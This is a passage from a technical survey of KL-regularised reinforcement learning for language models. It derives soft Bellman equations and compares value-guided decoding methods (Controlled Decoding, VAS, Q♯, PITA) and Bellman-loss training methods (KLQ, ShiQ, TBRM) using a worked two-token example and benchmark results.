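Here $V(s)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities $\pi^*$ sum to 1. Taking logarithms of the second formula gives $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \tau \log(\pi^*(a \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s))$. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel and leave

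$$V(s) - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)(s).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimal policy, and $V(s)$ is the value it achieves.

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the response. At the last token, $Q$ equals the reward, which gives $V$ for the state before that token. The Bellman equation $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$ then gives $Q$ one token earlier, and the same steps repeat for each earlier token. *PITA* (Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) gives the full induction. These formulas for $Q$, $V$ and $\pi^*$ are the soft Bellman equations, which *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) credits to work from 2008.

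The best policy is thus an exponential tilt of the reference policy. If one token's $Q$ exceeds another's by $\tau$ points, the tilt multiplies the first token's odds relative to the second by $e$, or about 2.7. The soft value $V$ lies between the reference policy's average reward and the highest reward it could reach. In the two-token problem, prefix B has an average proxy reward of 1.05 and a maximum of 6. Its soft value is 1.13 at $\tau = 3$, 1.91 at $\tau = 1$ and 5.54 at $\tau = 0.1$.

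### Why samples from the reference model are enough

For text, the equations simplify further. Divide $V(s)$ by $\tau$, exponentiate, and replace $Q$ using the Bellman equation:

$$e^{V(s)/\tau} = \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{r(s,a)/\tau}\, e^{V(s')/\tau}.$$

The last factor has the same form as the left-hand side, so we can expand it again, one token at a time, until the response ends. Every reward along the way is zero except the last, which leaves

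$$V(s) = \tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{R(x,y)/\tau}\big].$$

A developer can therefore have the reference model finish a partial response many times, score each result, average the exponentiated scores and take the logarithm. This doesn't require bootstrapping or knowing the best policy. For a complete response, the product of the token probabilities is $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(R(x,y) - V(x))/\tau}$.

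The expansion relies on deterministic transitions. If a model calls a search engine, its next state depends on what the search returns. $Q$ then contains an average over search results inside the exponential, so the expansion no longer holds. Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that tilting whole trajectories in this setting can also change the probabilities of outcomes that the policy doesn't control.

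Zhang proves that the mean of the sampled exponentiated scores is unbiased, but that its logarithm underestimates the soft value on average. Zhang measures KL from the sampler, but the proof works for any fixed reference policy. A small $\tau$ also makes the mean more sensitive to rare high rewards. Suppose a developer samples 100 continuations of B with $\tau = 1$. There is a 37% chance that none of them is z, in which case the estimate of $V(B)$ is 1.00 instead of 1.91. If two of them are z, the estimate is 2.37.

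### The two-token problem under a KL penalty

At $\tau = 1$, the soft values of the two first tokens are

$$V(A) = \log(0.5e^1 + 0.5e^2) = 1.62, \qquad V(B) = \log(0.99e^1 + 0.01e^6) = 1.91.$$

B now ranks above A, although the reference policy gets a lower average reward after B than after A. The best policy chooses B 57% of the time. After B, it chooses z 60% of the time, so about a third of its responses are "B z".

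| | Reference policy | Best policy at $\tau = 3$ | Best policy at $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "B z" | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.34 |
| Expected proxy reward | 1.275 | 1.43 | 3.03 |
| Expected true reward | 1.235 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| KL from the reference policy (nats) | 0 | 0.03 | 1.25 |

These values are exact, so the loss of true reward comes entirely from the reward model's score for "B z", which is 5 points above its score for "B e". At $\tau = 1$ the tilt multiplies the odds of z against e by $e^5$, or about 148, which more than offsets z's rarity. At $\tau = 3$ the factor is only 5.3.

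If the penalty is weak, the reward model's error still affects the policy, and if it is strong, the true reward barely improves. At $\tau = 3$ the true reward rises by less than 0.01. No other setting does much better, and the highest true reward is about 1.25, at $\tau$ near 5. If the reward model had scored "B z" correctly, the penalty at $\tau = 1$ would have given a true reward of 1.48.

The same $\tau$ applies to both z and d, but the real gain comes from choosing d over c. A value of $\tau$ large enough to suppress z also lowers the probability of d after A, which falls from 0.73 at $\tau = 1$ to 0.58 at $\tau = 3$. Other measures of divergence would penalise rare tokens differently, but a measure that compares the policy only with the reference still doesn't take into account that the preference data support d and not z.

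### What an ordinary value function leaves out

Exponentiating the $Q$ of an ordinary critic, trained with no KL terms, gives a different policy. How it differs depends on which policy's values the critic has learned.

Suppose the critic has learned the values of the best policy without a penalty. It assigns B a value of 6, because that policy would always follow B with z. Under the penalty, the policy generates z after B only 60% of the time and is penalized for the divergence when it does. The critic's value for B omits those future KL penalties, so the policy chooses B far too often.

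A critic that has learned the reference policy's values is wrong for a different reason. Its values are correct only if the reference model writes every later token, so they leave out both future KL penalties and the reward that steering those tokens would bring. Zhang notes that neither kind of ordinary value solves the soft Bellman equations in general. The table compares all three at $\tau = 1$.

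| Values used in the tilt | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of "B z" | Proxy reward | KL | Proxy reward minus $\tau$ × KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft values | 1.62 | 1.91 | 0.34 | 3.03 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary values of the reference policy | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.23 | 2.61 | 0.91 | 1.71 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary values of the best unpenalised policy | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0.59 | 3.96 | 2.66 | 1.30 | −0.75 |

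Soft values do best on the penalised objective because they solve it exactly. The unpenalised values barely improve on the unchanged model's score of 1.275. On true reward, however, the reference policy's ordinary values beat the soft values, because the soft values are better at finding the highest score, which is wrong in this case.

### Steering a model without changing its weights

The tilt suggests a way to improve a model by training only a value network, not the model itself. At each step, a program takes the reference model's next-token probabilities, multiplies each by an exponentiated value from this network, rescales them to sum to 1 and samples a token.

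Two early methods do this with the reference policy's ordinary values. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trains a value network either to predict the final reward of sampled responses or to minimize a Bellman error. The Bellman error compares the network's value for each partial response with the average of its values one token later, weighted by the reference model's probabilities. On a task that rewarded long replies, the Bellman-trained network predicted the reward with much less noise.

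Token-by-token steering gave little improvement on helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by a larger language model. A block variant, which repeatedly samples $K$ continuations of a few tokens each and keeps the one with the highest value, did better. On the length task, six candidates per block matched picking the best of 50 complete responses, at a similar KL. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the block method beat PPO but did worse than picking the best complete response. The value network's accuracy may have limited the block method. It identified the preferred response in 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model.

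Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, tested a similar method, VAS, on summarisation with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge, GPT-4, preferred VAS to PPO in 60.1% of comparisons on average, and preferred VAS to the best of 128 sampled responses in 49.1% of comparisons. When the reward favoured conciseness, PPO scored higher on the reward than VAS, but GPT-4 preferred the VAS summaries 56.2% of the time. This looks like over-optimisation by PPO, and is some evidence that steering a frozen model can reduce it.

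Steering also works on models whose weights are private. Han and colleagues used a 1-billion-parameter value network to steer GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, which returned the five most likely next tokens. On a task that required calls to a home-search tool, the success rate rose from 62.8% to 84.5% when the prompt included an example, and from 17.4% to 27.9% when it didn't.

### Do these methods solve the KL-regularised problem?

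Zhou and colleagues argue that methods that tilt by the reference policy's ordinary values don't solve the KL-constrained problem. Han and colleagues state as a proposition that this tilt solves it. The two-token example contradicts that proposition, since the tilt reaches 1.71 and soft values reach 1.77.

Mudgal and colleagues make a narrower claim, which is correct. Their objective includes only the gain and KL penalty for the next token, and assumes that the reference model generates the rest of the response. They acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than the usual one for whole responses. The assumption fails as soon as the program also steers the token after that.

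Zhou and colleagues use a small tree to show how much this can matter. The left branch always gives a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the reference policy gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward there is 0.05. As $\tau$ shrinks towards zero, tilting the reference policy by these averages leads to always going left for a reward of 0.1, while the exact solution goes right and takes the path with a reward of 1.

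They also use the tree to argue that Controlled Decoding drifts further than the exact solution when the left branch is rare. If the reference policy goes left with probability $p_L$ and right with probability $p_R$, they give the limiting KL as $\log(1/p_L)$ for Controlled Decoding and $\log(1/p_R)$ for the exact solution. But the second expression omits the choice of the 5% path after going right, which adds $\log 20$, or about 3 nats. Controlled Decoding therefore drifts further only if $p_L$ is below 1/21.

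The exact solution maximises reward minus $\tau$ times KL in general, not only in the tree, so no other policy can earn more reward at the same KL. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters when the values are learned.

### How Q♯ learns the soft value

Q♯ (Q-sharp), the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, tilts by the soft value. Its network learns the whole distribution of final rewards that the reference model would earn after a given token, and the program computes $Q$ from that distribution. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the distribution is a single number, the probability $p$ of ending up correct:

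$$Q(s,a) = \tau \log\big(1 - p + p\, e^{1/\tau}\big).$$

For other rewards, the network can divide the range of scores into bins and predict a probability for each. In both cases, training is ordinary supervised learning with a fixed target.

The training data need some care. A value network trained only on the reference model's responses may be inaccurate on the text that the steered model writes. Q♯ therefore collects data in rounds:

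1. The steered model writes a response up to a randomly chosen point.
2. The unsteered reference model finishes it.
3. The algorithm records the final reward as a label for each token from that point on.
4. The network trains on the data from all the rounds so far.

The reference model has to finish the response because the formula for the soft value averages over its continuations.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and two tokens are equally likely under the reference model but lead to a correct answer with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25. At $\tau = 0.1$, the setting in most of the experiments, Q♯ makes the better token about twice as likely as the other, which is nearly the same as keeping only the reference model's correct answers. Ordinary values make it $e^{(0.5-0.25)/0.1}$, or about 12, times as likely, and they apply this kind of reweighting at every token.

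### What the guarantee covers

Zhou and colleagues prove that the steered policies approach the best KL-regularised policy. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected reward minus $\tau$ times its KL from the reference policy. For 0/1 rewards, $K$ rounds and responses of $H$ tokens, their bound has the form

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_k)\big] \;\lesssim\; |\mathcal A| \left( \sqrt{L \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1-p_h}{p_h}\Big]} \;+\; L \max_h \frac{1}{p_h} \right),$$

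with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible tokens, and $p_h$ is the reference model's chance of a correct answer after token $h$. $L$ is $\log(1/\delta)$ plus the learner's total excess prediction loss, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. If $L$ stays bounded, the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{K}$. When the reference model's outcomes vary little, it shrinks faster.

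The main assumption is that the network can represent the true probabilities. Guarantees for bootstrapped methods usually need the stronger assumption that the network can also represent every target bootstrapping might produce. Q♯ doesn't need this stronger assumption because it doesn't bootstrap.

The bound is still loose for real language models. It grows in proportion to vocabulary size, which is usually tens of thousands of tokens. It is also infinite if the reference model can reach a partial response from which it never recovers. A more general version remains finite in that case, but contains a factor as large as $e^{1/\tau}$, which is about 22,000 at $\tau = 0.1$. The algorithm in the proof also tries a random token at the switching point, which the practical version doesn't.

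None of this concerns the quality of the reward. With enough data in the two-token problem, Q♯ would converge to the policy that writes "B z" 34% of the time at $\tau = 1$.

### Star graphs and mathematics

A star graph has several paths leading out from a central node. Given the list of edges and a goal, the model must write the path to that goal. Models trained on next-token prediction learn the shortcut of picking a first node at random and following its path to the end. With $d$ paths, they are right $1/d$ of the time.

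Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on 200,000 graphs until they had this habit, then tried to correct it with another 200,000. Bobbili and colleagues repeated the comparison. With five paths of length five, the starting model scored 19.8%. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, scored 13.1%, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a reward model, scored 0%. Q♯, which steers with soft values, scored 97.0%, and Controlled Decoding, which steers with ordinary values, scored 98.6%. Steering helped, but soft values had no advantage over ordinary ones.

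The two methods differ more clearly on the mathematics tests. A 1-billion-parameter value network steered 8-billion-parameter Llama models on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and MATH, which contains harder competition problems. The figures are the percentage of problems solved with one sample and the KL from the reference model.

| Test and reference model | Reference model | Controlled Decoding (KL) | Q♯ (KL) |
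|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 69.1 | 77.8 (6.39) | 78.4 (2.65) |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 84.5 (7.43) | 85.1 (3.67) |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 25.4 | 24.9 (15.27) | 27.1 (7.14) |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 45.3 (26.8) | 46.7 (8.69) |

Q♯ was more accurate than Controlled Decoding in every row, but only by 0.6 to 2.2 points. On GSM8K, 0.6 points is about eight problems. Its KL was much lower, between a third and a half of Controlled Decoding's. Controlled Decoding was also harder to tune. As $\tau$ fell, its KL rose steeply, and its accuracy on GSM8K eventually dropped below that of the unsteered model.

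Even Q♯ probably drifted further from the reference model than it had to. For a 0/1 reward, the exact solution's KL on a problem can't exceed either $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the reference model's chance of solving it, or $1/\tau$, which is 10 here. For a model that solves 43.9% of problems, these limits imply an average KL of at most about 5.6 nats, but Q♯'s measured KL with that model on MATH was 8.69. Errors in the learned values are a likely cause, although the sampling settings may account for part of the gap.

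The small value network could also steer much larger models. A 1-billion-parameter network raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a 3-billion-parameter network raised it to 64.1%. The gains with Llama 3 70B were about one percentage point.

Several design choices improved accuracy on GSM8K validation problems. Learning the distribution gave 82.3%, compared with 81.4% for a squared-error loss. A second round of data collection raised accuracy to 83.5%. With only one round, labelling just the token at the switching point, instead of all the tokens after it, lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 80.5%.

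These experiments used the correctness of the final answer as the reward, so the proxy reward was the same as the gold reward and RLHF's kind of over-optimisation could hardly arise. They show that soft values obtain more reward with less drift from the reference policy, but they do not test what happens when the reward model is wrong.

### Learning from preferences without a reward model

PITA, the method of Bobbili and colleagues, goes some way towards filling this gap. It learns the values needed for steering from comparisons between responses. For each partial response, the reference model writes one standard completion by always choosing its most likely token. Let $P(y)$ be the probability that a judge prefers another completion $y$ to the standard one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between their rewards is $\log\big(P(y)/(1-P(y))\big)$. Substituting this into the soft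 Bellman equations gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{1-P(y)}\right)^{1/\tau}\right].$$

The standard completion's own reward cancels, because it is the same for every next token.

As an approximation, the practical algorithm trains its network to predict the average probability of winning after each token and uses that average in place of the individual probabilities. Because it averages before exponentiating, much as Controlled Decoding does, it loses information about rare but very good completions.

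Bobbili and colleagues compared PITA with Q♯ on GSM8K. They also tested Q♯-HF, a version of Q♯ that uses a reward model learned from preferences instead of the true correctness labels.

| Method, with Llama 3 8B | One sample correct (%) | Majority of eight correct (%) | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 69.1 | 85.8 | – |
| Q♯ with correctness labels | 78.4 | 88.1 | 2.65 |
| Q♯-HF | 67.2 | 78.1 | 2.48 |
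| PITA | 77.1 | 86.2 | 6.15 |

PITA came close to Q♯ in single-sample accuracy but drifted more than twice as far from the reference policy. Bobbili and colleagues attribute the drift to the language model that supplied some of the preferences. The averaging may also have contributed, since PITA's KL is close to the 6.39 that Controlled Decoding reached on the same test.

The preferences were unusually reliable because a correct answer was automatically preferred to a wrong one, and the language model decided only between two correct answers or two wrong ones. PITA also needs new comparisons in each round, between completions of text that the steered model has begun. Collecting these from human annotators would be slow and expensive.

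Q♯-HF is the closest of these tests to ordinary RLHF, and it performed worse than the model it was meant to improve. Bobbili and colleagues attribute this to unstable reward-model training. Q♯-HF had the lowest KL divergence from the reference policy of the three steered models, so staying close to that policy did not protect it from a poor reward.

### The cost of steering at run time

A fine-tuned model needs no more computation to run than the original, but a steered model also needs the value network for every token it generates. VAS evaluates the $k$ tokens most likely under the reference model and gives all the others the average value of those $k$. If the reference model needs $m$ units of computation per token and the value network needs $n$, the total is proportional to $m + kn$, according to Han and colleagues. With $k = 20$ and networks of equal size, this is 21 times the computation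 of normal generation. Using a 1-billion-parameter value network to steer a 7-billion-parameter model reduces this to about four times.

Han and colleagues report that VAS still needs at most a sixth of the compute used to generate 128 responses and choose the best. A small value network loses some quality, but the 1-billion-parameter one beat the fine-tuned starting model in 68% of comparisons on a chat task.

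Q♯ reduces the computation further. It places the 20 most likely tokens after the partial response and prevents them from influencing one another, so a single pass of the value network evaluates them all. Zhou and colleagues found that 20 candidates worked about as well as the full vocabulary. A network that outputs values for the whole vocabulary at once is simpler, but it was about one point less accurate on both mathematics tests.

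In the block version of Controlled Decoding, the reference model must write $K$ candidates for every block, so Mudgal and colleagues say its throughput is comparable to that of choosing the best of $K$ full responses. But users wait only for the first block before they see any text.

Developers can adjust the KL strength, set by $\tau$, without retraining Q♯, because the reward distribution it learns doesn't depend on $\tau$. Brown and colleagues give up this flexibility and use the soft Bellman equations to train the language model's own weights, which avoids the extra computation Q♯ needs at run time.

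## How do Bellman-error losses train the language model itself?

To train the language model's own weights with the soft Bellman equations, an algorithm has to express the critic's values in terms of the model's probabilities.

### The language model as part of its own critic

For the best policy under a KL penalty, the soft Bellman equations imply

$$Q(s,a) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + V(s).$$

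Conversely, if we define $Q$ by this formula for any policy $\pi$ and any function $V$, then $\pi$ is exactly the reference policy tilted by $Q$. The language model thus supplies the differences in $Q$ between tokens, and the critic only has to supply one number for each state, the value $V$. Any loss that corrects $Q$ therefore also changes the language model's probabilities.

In the two-token problem at $\tau = 1$, the best policy follows B with z 60% of the time, and the soft value of B is 1.91. The identity gives $\log(0.60/0.01) + 1.91 = 6.0$ for z and $\log(0.40/0.99) + 1.91 = 1.0$ for e, which are the two proxy rewards.

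In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017), Schulman, Chen and Abbeel used this decomposition to show that a gradient step on a squared loss for $Q$ combines a policy-gradient step with a step on the value function's loss. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO amounts to a form of Q-learning over tokens.

### KL-regularised Q-learning

Brown and colleagues used the identity to build an online RLHF algorithm, KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ). The policy starts as the SFT model, which is also the reference, so the log-ratio is zero everywhere at first. $V$ comes from a value head, a small, randomly initialised output layer on the language model. As in PPO, the sampler generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them.

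The algorithm then computes a one-step gap for each token. Under a KL penalty, the next state is worth the policy's average $Q$ there minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence. When $Q$ has the form above, the log-ratios in these two terms cancel and only $V(s_{t+1})$ is left:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - Q(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward model's score at the last token and zero elsewhere. The training target, called a $\lambda$-return, adds the later gaps with shrinking weights, and the loss is the squared distance from it:

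$$G_t = Q(s_t,a_t) + \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - G_t)^2\big].$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the target is the final score minus $\tau$ times the log-ratios of all later tokens. At $\lambda = 0$, the target depends only on the next state's value, so information about the final score would move back through the response very slowly.

KLQ has no separate policy loss, yet it is close to PPO. If we substitute the formula for $Q$ into $\delta_t$, we get PPO's one-step gap, including the KL penalty in the reward. The weighted sum of gaps is therefore PPO's advantage $\hat A_t$. The reference probabilities in $Q_\theta$ and $G_t$ also cancel, and the loss becomes

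$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V_\theta(s_t) - V_{\text{old}}(s_t) - \hat A_t\right)^2\right].$$

On the first gradient step after sampling, this loss moves the policy in the direction $\hat A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, just as PPO does. On later steps, PPO stops pushing once the probability ratio reaches its clip limit, whereas KLQ keeps moving the ratio toward a specific target. If $\tau = 0.05$, the advantage is 0.1 and $V$ does not change, the target log-ratio is 2, which would make the token 7.4 times as likely. PPO's usual clip limit is 1.2 times. In the experiments, KLQ took only four gradient steps on each batch, which probably kept the policy far from such targets.

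The value head is also needed to make the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the sampler is the reference policy and the batch contains both e and z after B. The loss at $\tau = 1$ can then reach zero only if z has probability 0.60 and $V(B)$ is 1.91. If the batch contains only e, many combinations of probability and value give zero loss, including incorrect ones.

### A PPO variant with a reversed penalty

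Brown and colleagues prove a more general connection with PPO. They multiply the sum of gaps in the target by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that a smaller $\alpha$ keeps the target closer to the current $Q$. If every update minimises the loss exactly, the new policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\hat A^{Q}(s,a)\big] - \tau_{\text{old}}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}})(s) - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})(s), \qquad \tau_{\text{old}} = \tau\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

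The advantage $\hat A^{Q}$ leaves out the KL penalty at the current token because the last term already includes it. An early variant of PPO has the same form but penalises $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi)$ instead. Like the KL term in GRPO's loss, this divergence grows less than the penalty used here when a rare token becomes much more likely.

The proof assumes that every state and token has some chance of appearing in the data, and that $Q$ can take any form. It also covers a slightly different method from the one Brown and colleagues tested. They set $\alpha = 1$ in all their experiments, which makes $\tau_{\text{old}}$ zero and removes the penalty for diverging from the sampler.

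### KLQ against PPO

The experiments used Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on two tasks. In TL;DR the model summarises Reddit posts, and in Anthropic-HH it writes the next reply in a conversation. Each run covered 75,000 responses and took about five hours on four GPUs. Both algorithms took their settings, including $\tau = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, from a software library where other developers had tuned them for PPO.

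KLQ and PPO finished with similar rewards, although KLQ lagged slightly at times on Anthropic-HH. Their running times were almost identical. Brown and colleagues then varied $\tau$ and compared the reward-model score with the KL divergence from the SFT model. The trade-off curves for KLQ and PPO were about equal, and most of the differences looked like noise.

GPT-4o mini also compared the two algorithms' responses, and it preferred KLQ's more often at every KL strength on both tasks. This could mean that KLQ produces better text at the same proxy reward and drift, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per task, each judged in two orders to control for position. With 32 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The same prompts were also reused at every KL strength, so the consistent preference is weaker evidence than it would be with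 new prompts each time.

The tests of $\lambda$ help show whether the critic's values are useful. For KLQ, $\lambda = 0.95$ was about the best setting, although KLQ sometimes learned faster at first with a higher $\lambda$. *Back to Basics* had found $\lambda = 1$ best for PPO. Brown and colleagues take the KLQ result as a sign that bootstrapping is useful when each prompt has only one response.

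### ShiQ uses the logits as values

KLQ still needs a value head. Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, found a way to do without one by using a spare number in the language model's output. A language model produces a raw score, or logit, $\ell(s,a)$ for each token, and its probabilities are

$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{\ell(s,a) - v(s)}, \qquad v(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{\ell(s,a)}.$$

The quantity $v(s)$ is the log-partition, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding 5 to every logit in a state raises $v(s)$ by 5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model can therefore store a value in $v(s)$ without affecting what it writes.

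ShiQ (short for "shifted Q") sets $V(s) = \tau[v(s) - v_{\text{ref}}(s)]$, where $v_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's log-partition. The identity then reduces to

$$Q(s,a) = \tau\,[\ell(s,a) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)].$$

So $Q$ is just $\tau$ times the change in a token's logit since the start of training.

Clavier and colleagues reach this form through three changes to a standard soft Q-learning loss. In the standard version, the network outputs $Q$ itself, so generating text requires running the reference model too and combining the two outputs. The first change moves the reference probabilities into the logits, so the trained model can generate text in the ordinary way.

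At the start of training, the reference model's logits don't satisfy the new Bellman equation, because its log-partition varies arbitrarily from state to state. Even if every reward were zero, the loss would change a policy that was already optimal. Subtracting $v_{\text{ref}}$ fixes this by making the loss zero when the rewards are zero and the model hasn't changed.

The last change speeds up learning from a single final reward. A one-step loss moves information about the reward back by about one token per update, so a response of 300 tokens needs about 300 updates before its first token learns anything. ShiQ adds up the Bellman equations from each position to the end of the response:

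$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( R(x,y) - \tau \sum_{k=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_k \mid s_k)} - \tau\,[v(s_t) - v_{\text{ref}}(s_t)] \right)^2.$$

The method can use scored responses from any source and doesn't need them in pairs. Clavier and colleagues prove that the loss's only minimum is the best KL-regularised policy, provided the data cover every response the reference model could write. A language model gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, so no finite dataset meets this condition. For responses missing from the data, the trained model's behaviour depends on how its network generalises.

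ShiQ was tested on fixed data with a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, it reached about the same reward and KL divergence as contrastive policy gradient (CoPG), a method that needs two responses per prompt. DPO reached a narrower range of rewards. On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, DPO matched the rewards of ShiQ and CoPG but drifted much further from the reference model. ShiQ did best on BFCL-V3, where a model makes function calls over several turns and can earn a reward at each turn, but that test set had only 40 examples.

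When only the multi-step sum was removed from ShiQ, the model failed to learn well from the final reward, and removing only the shift by $v_{\text{ref}}$ made it start with a higher loss and end up worse. But a version that kept only the first term of the outer sum, with one squared error for the whole response, did about as well as full ShiQ.

The experiments on preference data measured success by reward-model score. Clavier and colleagues acknowledge that ShiQ assumes a reliable reward model and that the KL penalty is its only safeguard in regions where the reward model is wrong.

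### One squared residual for the whole response

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (TBRM) also uses a single squared error per response. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, start from the classical approach of minimising the squared Bellman error at every token. With logits as action values, and in units of $\tau$, the error at one token is

$$\ell(s_t,a_t) - \frac{r_t}{\tau} - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t) - v(s_{t+1}).$$

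Since $\ell(s_t,a_t) = \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + v(s_t)$, each error contains the difference $v(s_t) - v(s_{t+1})$. When we add the errors along a response, every intermediate $v$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first remains, and the squared sum is

$$\left( v(x) - \frac{R(x,y)}{\tau} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} \right)^2.$$

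*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Li, 2026) gives the loss in this form. Apart from a constant factor, this loss is the one-term version of ShiQ without the shift by $v_{\text{ref}}$.

Positive and negative errors at individual tokens can cancel, so their sum can be zero even when the individual errors are not. This is harmless if the sum is zero for every possible response, because each response then has probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\tau - v(x)}$, which is the best KL-regularised policy. With limited data, however, the loss fixes only the total change in log-probability over each response, and the way the network generalises determines how that change is divided among the tokens.

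Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM converges to nearly the best KL-regularised policy, even when other policies wrote the training responses. The proof requires deterministic transitions and a model that can represent the solution. An inequality behind it, which Li also states, shows where coverage comes in. If $\Delta(y)$ is the summed error for response $y$ and $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, then

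$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 2\tau \max_{\pi \in \{\pi^*,\, \hat\pi\}} \Big| \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\Delta(y)\big] \Big|,$$

where $J$ is expected reward minus $\tau$ times KL. The right-hand side averages over responses from the best policy and the trained policy, but training minimises the error on responses in the data. A low training loss is reassuring only if the data include the kinds of response that those two policies write.

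On six mathematics benchmarks, TBRM beat GRPO by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Its best result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 30.5% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. It scored higher than PPO while using 22.5% less training time and 33% less GPU memory. It needs no critic or clipping, and it beat PPO with only one response per prompt. A program checked the answers, so these results are about efficiency and don't test whether TBRM protects against a faulty reward model.

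### What the log-partition does

TBRM adjusts $v(x)$ as part of training. If the fit is perfect, $\tau v(x)$ equals the soft value of the prompt:

$$V(x) = \tau \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\tau}.$$

This is a log-partition over whole responses. A program can easily sum the exponentiated logits of a hundred thousand tokens, but it can't list all possible responses. Every method that trains on the log-ratio of whole responses therefore needs a substitute for this sum, and errors in the substitute affect training.

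One tempting substitute is the average reward. Zhang proves an identity that shows what this omits. For a fixed reference policy, it reads

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(x,y)\big] + \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

In the two-token problem at $\tau = 1$, the average reward is 1.275 and the soft value is 1.77. The 0.50 difference is the KL term, which is large when the best policy differs a lot from the reference, for example when a rare response has a very high score.

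An error of $\varepsilon$ in the estimate of $V(x)$ adds $\varepsilon$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to the gradient. If the responses come from the current policy, this average is zero in expectation and the error only adds noise. If they come from an older policy, the error creates a bias. An estimate that is too low makes all the sampled responses more likely, which pulls the policy back towards the older one, while an estimate that is too high makes them all less likely, whatever their quality. If a reward model's typical score is −4, leaving out $V(x)$ would push the policy away from everything in the batch.

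Comparing several responses to one prompt avoids the problem, because they all share the same $V(x)$. CoPG subtracts one response's error from another's, which cancels $V(x)$ exactly. Li modifies TBRM in a similar way, subtracting the average error of the other responses to the same prompt while keeping a small weight on the original loss. On Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, this raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts from 74% to 84%. Accuracy with one attempt rose only from 55% to 56%. The study was small and covered a single task.

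When a prompt has only one response, there is no second response to subtract. Estimating $V(x)$ from that one response also fails, because the estimate equals the response's own reward. TBRM and ShiQ can use single responses because their networks learn $v(x)$ across many prompts.

### Bellman Policy Optimization

The methods above need a soft value because they aim directly for the best KL-regularised policy. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, aim for one improvement step from the sampler. Their method, BPO, starts from policy mirror descent, which maximises

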